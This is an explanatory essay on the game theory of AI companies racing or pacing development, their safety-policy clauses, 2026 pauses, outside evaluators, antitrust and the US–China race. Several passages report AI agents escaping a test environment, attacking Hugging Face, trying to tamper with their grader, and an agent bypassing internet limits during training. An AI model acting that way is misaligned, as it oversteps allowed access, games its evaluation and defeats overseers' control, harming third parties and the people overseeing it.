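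With a hazard of 0.9, racing still harms outsiders, but it also leaves both firms worse off than pacing would, which is the kind of failure the earlier sections described. The firms would sign a binding agreement to pace, and information about each other's conduct can help them pace without one. With a hazard of 0.3, they would refuse to sign unless someone made racing less profitable.

At a hazard of 0.3, a firm would prefer pacing if it also had to bear an extra private loss of about 0.38 when the disaster came. That is nearly as much as the whole firm is worth when both firms pace. Collecting this sum afterwards might be difficult, because the disaster would have ended the firm's profits.

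Cooperation between the firms does not guarantee outsiders' safety either, because that depends on what the firms cooperate to do. Fudenberg and Koh show that if profits respond strongly enough to a firm's own capability, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. This does not happen in their numerical example, because the discount rate is too high.

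### How long a firm can cheat unseen

So far in the formal model, each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. In practice, an AI company has internal AI models that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh therefore let a firm hide a new capability for a fixed detection lag, L. The firm then deploys the model, which starts to bring in profits and add to the risk.

The first case has two firms that start level at the threshold and can never see each other. Each firm chooses once whether to pace or race forever.

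| Hazard | Both pace | Race alone | Both race | Pace alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.222 |

With a hazard of 0.9, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each firm ends up with 0.345 instead of 0.4. With a hazard of 1.5, it is a trust dilemma.

The middle row changes if the other firm can see cheating and respond immediately. The firm that cheats then gets 0.345, the value of a race between equals, instead of 0.417. It no longer gains by cheating, so the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

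The lag determines where between these two values the payoff from cheating falls. A firm that races in secret for L time units builds a lead of L(1 − g). The rival starts racing too once it finds out, but it never closes the gap because neither firm can go faster than 1. With a hazard of 0.9, the payoff from cheating is 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L), which exceeds the 0.4 from pacing once L is longer than about 0.61. At that point the cheating firm has a lead of about 0.3, and for as long as the race lasts, this keeps its profits about 36 per cent higher than in a race between equals.

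The longest lag that still allows pacing depends heavily on the danger:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

Below 0.5, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, because both firms prefer to race. At 1.0 or above, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm would gain nothing by racing even if it were never caught. Transparency can therefore help sustain pacing only at intermediate levels of risk. Even there it doesn't guarantee pacing, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. If the firms are tied and one slows down alone, it falls behind without reducing the risk.

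The figure of 0.61 should not be read as seven months, because that assumes the time unit is a year. A discount rate of 3 would then make a dollar of next year's profit worth five cents today, and a race would have a 59 per cent chance of causing a disaster within the year. The example shows how the quantities are related and does not estimate them for real companies. It implies that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance to outside evaluators working inside the company.

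### Will the rival notice, and will it stop?

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied a harsher version of the problem, in which a firm that stops advancing the technology can never resume. The danger comes only from further advances, so it disappears when the last firm stops, and the firms can keep earning from what they have built.

Competition does only limited damage if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Neither firm goes beyond the point at which it would stop even if it expected its rival never to advance again, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too. In one example, where better technology lowers production costs, a monopolist would stop at a technology level of 0.511 and two competitors at 0.588 at most.

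In the next version of the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random lag. The lag hurts the firm that stops first, because its rival keeps profiting and endangering both firms until the news arrives. If the news is slow enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a lag helps a firm that cheats by giving it time to build a lead.

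In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, "slow enough" means an average lag of more than 15 time units. The hazard rate is 1, so a race has about a three in ten million chance of lasting that long. With these numbers, slow news is hardly the main obstacle. A firm will tolerate a long wait for its rival to respond because stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, while racing forever is worth less than 1.2 times.

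Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a "crazy type" that will never stop, whatever it sees. With the same numbers and an average lag of two time units, there are three possibilities:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 9 per cent | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| About 9 to 17 per cent | Rational firms may stop immediately or race for ever |
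| Above about 17 per cent | Two rational firms probably stop, and more surely as trust rises |

If each firm puts that chance at one half, two rational firms race for ever with a probability of at most about 4 per cent. This is much more hopeful than Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, where a 5 per cent chance of facing a greedy opponent could make everybody arm. The results differ because of the payoffs. With a hazard of 1, a race is worth so little to a firm that it should accept a risk for even a modest chance of stopping it.

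Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can prevent two firms from stopping. When detection is slow, both may stop at an agreed date because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. When it is somewhat faster, each firm would rather continue until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When it is faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile because the other firm will soon follow. With a trust level of about 8 per cent, for example, a stop is possible when the average lag is above 2.3 time units or below 0.6, but not in between. In this example the problem arises only when trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent, so it is a weak argument against transparency in general.

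An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the danger depends on the winning team's choice. In this model, the risk can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is almost level with a rival also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

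In the 2016 model, each team chooses once, so it can't respond to what it later learns about the others. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models keep choosing, and information lets each one hold back when the others do. The two results therefore do not contradict each other. Publishing each company's capabilities could encourage a close race if no company can respond in time, but could help prevent one if they all can.

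### More than two firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had also found that extra teams could increase the danger.

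Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms above which all of them race even though each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI. As an invented example, suppose five firms have equal chances of winning a prize of 10, but there is a 40 per cent chance of a disaster in which every firm would instead lose 4, including any that had left the race. Each firm expects 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. If one firm leaves and the chance of disaster falls only to 38 per cent, that firm expects −1.52, so it is better off staying. In UChicago Harris (2026), an account from the authors' university, Dziuda explains that the disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

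A company in this position could sincerely warn about AGI while spending billions to build it. It could also want regulation out of self-interest, because common rules would relieve it of the pressure to keep up with rivals. Bueno de Mesquita makes the point about regulation himself. The model also implies that one firm can lead its rivals to slow down by credibly committing to move slowly. Limits on computing power or other resources have less certain effects. When there are few firms, giving them more resources may reduce the risk because they put some of the extra resources into safety.

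Polborn, one of the authors, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of players in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any player goes past an unknown limit, everyone suffers the disaster. The total risk therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions, however many players there are. The number of players does change how much each can gain from a slight edge. For N equal players this gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. The gain shrinks because a slight edge often decides a contest against one rival but seldom decides one against nine.

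Polborn concluded that two competitors are the worst case. His formula supports this when a player values winning less than avoiding the disaster, which seems a reasonable assumption if the disaster might kill everyone. If a player values winning more, three competitors can be worse than two. The 2026 model differs because each firm's division of resources affects the risk, and a more crowded race shifts resources away from safety. The number of firms therefore has no fixed effect on risk, so the claim that fewer competitors must be safer is not enough to justify consolidating the industry.

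Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that competition can also make firms deploy too late. A first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, but they may instead wait to learn from a rival's experiments rather than run their own.

Fudenberg and Koh's result about an immediately visible stop extends to more than two firms, since each remaining firm sees the others stop. The case in which a firm doubts that its rivals will respond is harder to extend. If a firm has four rivals and believes each has an independent 90 per cent chance of responding to restraint, the chance that all four will respond is only 66 per cent.

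### What the firms know and what they stand to lose

Both firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* know where the safety threshold is and how risk increases beyond it. Real companies may disagree about these. Suppose the true hazard is 0.9 but one firm believes it is 0.4. That firm values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it races even if it trusts its rival completely. Both firms must prefer pacing for it to happen, so one optimistic firm is enough to prevent it. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the player with the strongest desire to win determines how reckless everyone can be in equilibrium.

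Polborn's historical example is the fear during the Second World War that an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. Calculations put it slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn calls such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. The designers of an early hydrogen bomb later wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in the fuel was nearly inert, and the test released two and a half times the energy they had calculated.

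Restraint can still be possible when the threshold is unknown. *Racing to Ruin* can represent such a threshold as a constant risk, as long as the firms agree on the odds. Restraint becomes harder when they disagree, or when one firm has a commercial reason to believe the lower estimate of the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the threshold rises at a fixed speed, whatever the firms do. This leaves out two possibilities. A firm that slowed down might move its researchers to safety work, which would make the threshold rise faster and pacing easier. Slowing down might also hold safety research back, if that research needs access to the newest models.

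The assumption that a disaster ends both firms' profits contributes most to cooperation, but only because one firm's restraint can lead to the other's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a winner-takes-all race in which a shared disaster does not restrain the firms. A firm that deploys first may win, but it may also cause the disaster. If it waits and its rival deploys, it faces the same disaster with no chance of winning. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the firm's choice if the rival will deploy regardless. If the rival would also stop, the size does matter, because waiting reduces the danger.

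Existing risk can also weaken firms' incentive to stop developing a technology. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant in which the risk remains after everyone has stopped. Firms then respond to how much risk each further step adds. A uniformly higher level of risk prolongs the race, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have little future profit to protect.

Many serious disasters would leave AI companies in business. If a disaster destroyed half of both firms' future profits instead of all of them, a hazard of 0.9 would affect their decisions as a hazard of 0.45 does in the original model. That is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so both firms would prefer to race, even if the disaster were just as bad for everyone else.

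## What AI companies promised about slowing down, and what they did

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a voluntary safety policy listing the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. Each policy has a clause on how far those precautions depend on rivals' caution. In the second half of 2026, after a serious accident, both companies paused some of their work, and their chief executives called for the whole industry to slow down.

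### The rival clauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It sets two danger levels. A model at the High level could, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the Critical level could help an expert create a highly dangerous new weapon. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

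The rival clause lets OpenAI loosen these promises. If another developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require." It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it.

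Under its rule, OpenAI would behave roughly like a player in a trust dilemma, who holds back while others do and loosens up when they don't. (In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the player would loosen up either way.) But the rule is milder than simply matching rivals, because suspicion is not enough to trigger it. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, both sides armed because of what each expected the other to do. If both had followed OpenAI's rule, the arming could not have started. The drawback is that a careless rival keeps its advantage until OpenAI can prove what the rival is doing.

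Two companies that both keep this rule cannot push each other to loosen their restrictions, since each has to stay stricter than the other. But one careless company can still lead all the others to loosen theirs to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk protects less than it seems to, because it gets easier to meet as rivals get worse. Once a dangerous system is widely available, another one adds little risk. In Polborn's model, total risk depends only on the loosest restrictions, so everyone else could loosen theirs to the same point without adding risk. If each company's system adds some risk of its own, though, several small increases could add up to a large one that no single company's assessment would reveal.

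In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The commitment applied regardless of what anyone else did, but Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

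Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem." If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive quoted by Semafor asked what sense unilateral commitments made "if competitors are blazing ahead."

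Anthropic replaced the old pledge with three promises that depend on where its competitors stand. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic tentatively defines as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
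| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Under the first promise, Anthropic has nobody to race against for now and can use part of its lead to work on safety. It gives up less by slowing down this way than the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader lets its rival catch up. The second promise describes a trust dilemma, in which Anthropic offers restraint in return for restraint. Anthropic promises no delay in the situation it gave as its reason for the change, in which competitors are close and at least one of them is careless.

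The two companies also treat doubt about their rivals differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks them, whereas Anthropic's rule requires it to delay only if it has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful. That gets harder to establish with every additional rival, so the rule works like a high trust threshold. This comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which also lists precautions it expects to take whatever others do. Anthropic gave up the obligation to pause, but it clarified in April that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks fit.

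The legal publication Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is close to a textbook trust dilemma, but a company that intended to keep racing could have said it too. Bob Work's remark about autonomous weapons has the same weakness as evidence.

### From a break-in to a call to slow down

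In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could exploit software flaws. Most of them used an unreleased research model. The agents escaped their closed test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and they tried to tamper with the system grading them. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, describes this as the first time a leading AI developer verifiably lost control of one of its models during testing. The loss of control was temporary, unlike one in which humans can no longer stop the system.

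The break-in mattered for coordination because every developer got the same bad news at once. In the pacing model, one firm that underestimates the danger is enough to prevent restraint, so evidence that raises every firm's estimate together is unusually helpful. The break-in itself was not a security dilemma, since one company's test went wrong and another company suffered.

Later that month, staff at the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier," with more than 1,100 signatures. The AI Daily Brief listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division among the signatories. According to Fortune (2026), the letter said the world lacked the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. A company could support that request without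 slowing down. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company had by then paused some training of its own. It stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it classified its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model, limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The promise to halt at the Critical level coincided with a delay, but OpenAI itself decided when the new safeguards were good enough.

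Anthropic also had incidents. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those in July, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two would be worth far more now than in 2023, because current models are advanced enough for researchers to learn what goes wrong by studying them.

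Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, which would make it easier to see whether a company was racing but would not slow the company down.

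Other chief executives replied quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a version of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

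Musk soon added the qualification that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold back what they had developed, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Holding back releases is a much weaker restraint. It protects the public from the misuse that a release would allow, but the July agents were running mostly on a model that OpenAI had never released. A company that keeps developing in private is also building the hidden lead that makes cheating worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

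*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling the industry that "whoever wins AI wins." On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary, and the companies pledged in it to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes provisions on internal controls, auditors and board committees, but none on the speed of development.

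Meanwhile OpenAI had paused training again, after one of its agents got round the limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. The company announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

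### The evaluators arrive

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators within about a month. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR may publish its findings without approval, with limited redactions for information such as customer data and model architecture details.

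Even so, outsiders may not learn much of what METR sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to what a rival would most like to know. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than CNA had described. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

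That explanation may well be sincere, and it points to a security dilemma in verification. The details that would best convince OpenAI that Anthropic is not racing might also help OpenAI to race. An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing a conclusion and withholding the evidence, but then the rivals have to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so this judgement matters a good deal.

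Critics doubt that the evaluators are numerous or independent enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In the same article, another specialist, John Strand, welcomed the access as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. It also reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties don't prove that anyone's findings are biased, but evaluators help coordination only if rivals believe them, and rivals have more reason than most to be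 suspicious.

OpenAI had promised a similar arrangement. By early December, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* found that the laboratories were letting evaluators in but showing them less than an employee would see, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace the frontier more generally. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He also repeated that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was infeasible and undesirable.

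### Pausing alone and pausing together

AI work slowed several times in 2026, for different reasons:

| When | What slowed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Early summer | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 | US government restrictions |
| July and August | OpenAI paused some training and held back its largest run | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and worries about Astra |
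| August | Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and paused riskier training | Its own incidents |
| September | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Its agents' and models' behaviour |

None of these companies gave a rival's restraint as its reason. A company can have good reasons to pause alone. Suppose a week's pause costs it 1 million dollars, while carrying on brings a 10 per cent chance each week of an accident that would cost it 20 million. Carrying on then costs 2 million a week on average, so the company should pause whatever its rivals do, and it faces no dilemma. It should resume once its engineers get the weekly chance of an accident below 5 per cent.

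The real pauses look much like this. They followed incidents at the company that paused, and OpenAI's summer pause ended after a few weeks, without a similar promise from its competitors. They show that a developer will accept a short delay to fix a fault that could hurt the developer itself, but they provide little evidence about whether it would accept a long delay to reduce a danger that its rivals could create anyway, which is the case the rival clauses cover.

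The companies came closest to reciprocity on evaluators. Anthropic made an offer without waiting for others, and Altman promised almost at once that OpenAI, its main competitor, would match it. But they were matching each other's openness, and a company gives up much less by being open than by slowing down.

### A trust dilemma or cheap talk?

On a charitable reading, these companies are in a trust dilemma. Each would slow down if the others did, but it can't be sure they would, so it keeps going. This reading fits Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge and Amodei's insistence on evaluators, because a company in this position lacks good information about its rivals.

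A less charitable reading is that the companies gave up nothing by making the statements. Every company gains if its competitors slow down, so each has a reason to praise slowing down. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, even the players most eager to arm call themselves doves. The timing adds to the suspicion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially submitted draft papers for a public share offering and that xAI had recently raised 20 billion dollars. Alberto mentions the view that the essay was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's offering, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word.

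An action passes Kydd's test if a company that intended to race would have been unwilling to take it. Signing a letter or posting agreement clearly fails. The pauses were a larger sacrifice, but a racing company would also stop to repair a dangerous product. Admitting outside evaluators is harder to judge. They can publish embarrassing findings, which is a real risk for a company about to sell shares. But there is no agreed limit on the pace of development for them to enforce, so a company can admit them and keep racing openly. Meta signed the White House accord two weeks after Zuckerberg had implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, which suggests that accepting outside scrutiny is weak evidence of willingness to slow down.

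Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge fits neither reading well. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to keep it, which could be taken as proof that the company's promises are worthless. But if its promises didn't constrain it, Anthropic could have left the pledge in place and ignored it later. Instead it rewrote the pledge and took criticism for doing so, which suggests that it expected to be held to the wording. The episode is still a clear example of a commitment problem, since the company that made the promise was able to release itself from it.

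Amodei also argues that the payoffs are better than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Companies compete for staff, and many recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top." If he is right, a careless company loses talent, which lowers the reward for racing alone. The mechanism probably works best for precautions that are easy to copy. It is less obvious that a company would attract the best researchers by building its next model a year later than everyone else. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that Anthropic's strategy requires it to stay near the front in capability, which pushes its rivals to go faster.

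The same commentary calls on Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone. His answer matters because a trust dilemma exists only if the players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Amodei says he prefers a slower pace for all. If he would oppose a complete stop even with China taking part, he and the advocates of a stop don't share an interest in stopping, and verification would not resolve their disagreement.

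The evidence so far cannot settle whether the companies are in a trust dilemma or a Prisoner's Dilemma, because in both a company races while its rivals race. We could tell the two apart only by seeing what a company does when its rivals verifiably slow down, and none of the companies has faced that choice. The letters and endorsements do seem to be cheap talk, but it seems too harsh to say the same of the evaluators. It would be more informative if two companies delayed comparable training runs by a month, with evaluators at both confirming it, and then tried a longer delay.

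### May competitors agree to slow down?

Even companies that trusted each other might hesitate to make that agreement, because it could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warn that plaintiffs could describe a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing statutory protections for joint research only partly cover such an agreement. Before Amodei's essay, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had described concern inside the laboratories that working together on safety would attract regulators' scrutiny, and quoted Anthropic's request for official guidance.

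Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI said it didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Antitrust experts in the same article argue that existing doctrine allows companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks, and several cite an earlier official statement that companies may share cybersecurity information. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and treats the request for an exemption as a ruse.

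Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different things. Telling a competitor about a dangerous flaw is easy to defend, but agreeing with a competitor to release better products more slowly looks much more like what antitrust law exists to prevent, even if the motive is good. A proposal published in Lawfare aims to reduce the uncertainty without new legislation. Antitrust authorities would announce that they will assess good-faith safety research under the "rule of reason," which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harms, instead of condemning it automatically. That would help, but a company would still not know in advance whether a court would accept its reasons for delaying a release by a year.

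In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. These are only allegations, and agreeing with an essay is not obviously the same as making a deal. Still, companies in a trust dilemma need to tell each other that they will slow down if the others do, and the lawsuit gives their lawyers a reason to stop them saying it. By mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such cooperation needed special protection.

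A speed limit set by law would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a private agreement. It would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Amodei called regulating all the leading US developers the most effective method of pacing.

### Would slowing down protect the leaders?

The companies asking for rules already lead the industry. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, since the regulation would keep challengers out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. The Indian Express reported both objections. The American Conservative adds that only rich, established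 companies could afford to comply, and raises concerns about developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

An agreement to develop AI more slowly might raise the leaders' profits by averting a disaster or by sparing them the expense of competing. They would be equally keen to sign it in either case, so saying that they mean well doesn't settle why they want it. But the danger can be real even if they are acting out of self-interest. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies want common rules because competition forces them to take risks that they would all rather avoid.

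How a limit affects newcomers depends on its design. A limit that applies only at the frontier holds back the leaders and lets others catch up, which is the opposite of what a cartel would want, although nobody could overtake the leaders while the limit lasted. Anthropic's policy says that rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Gomez's objection applies more strongly to limits that the leading companies negotiate in private than to a public law that outsiders can inspect and amend. Compliance costs are a bigger problem. If audits and evaluators cost 20 million dollars a year, a company with 20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with 40 million would spend half. The size at which a company must meet these requirements may matter more to newcomers than the limit itself.

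## Whether the US–China AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a problem of trust

A government can limit how fast AI companies on its own territory develop the technology, but nobody can impose a limit on the United States and China together. Opponents of an American limit therefore usually argue that if the United States slowed down, China would take the lead, so racing is better for America whatever China does. If the same is true of China, the two countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Other researchers reply that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it expected the other to. Much of the dispute depends on assumptions about what winning is worth, how bad a catastrophe would be and who would cause it.

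### What winning is worth and what a catastrophe costs

The simplest model is in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND. Two identical countries each choose once between racing and restraint. One of them is certain to build AGI first and gets a payoff of A. The other gets a smaller payoff, B, from using what its rival has built. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that restrains itself while its rival races has a smaller chance, x. If either country races, both countries’ payoffs fall by c, which represents the dangers of haste, such as loss of control, misuse or war.

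Racing alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is larger, it is a trust dilemma. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the gain is 2:

| Outcome for a country | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 |
| Races alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |
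| Restrains alone | 3 | 1 |

In this model, the trust threshold is the gain divided by c, so it falls from 2/3 when c is 3 to 1/5 when c is 10.

However large c is, racing remains the best reply to a racing rival, because both countries suffer the full loss c once either races. A country that restrains itself alone gives up some of its chance of winning without reducing c. That would change if two hasty programmes were more dangerous than one. If c is 1 when one country races but 3.5 when both do, mutual racing is worth only 2.5, and the game becomes Chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken unrealistic for AGI, but acknowledge that the game would change if c depended on how many countries race.

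They also model the race over many rounds. AGI arrives in each round with some probability, and until it does, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. Suppose c is 1, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Each country earns 1 per round if both restrain themselves and 0.5 if both race, while a country that races alone earns 1.5. If each would respond to a breach by racing permanently, restraint can last as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below a half. If a round is the time it takes to notice a breach and respond, slower detection raises the chance that AGI arrives within a round. This makes restraint harder to sustain, just as believing that AGI is close does.

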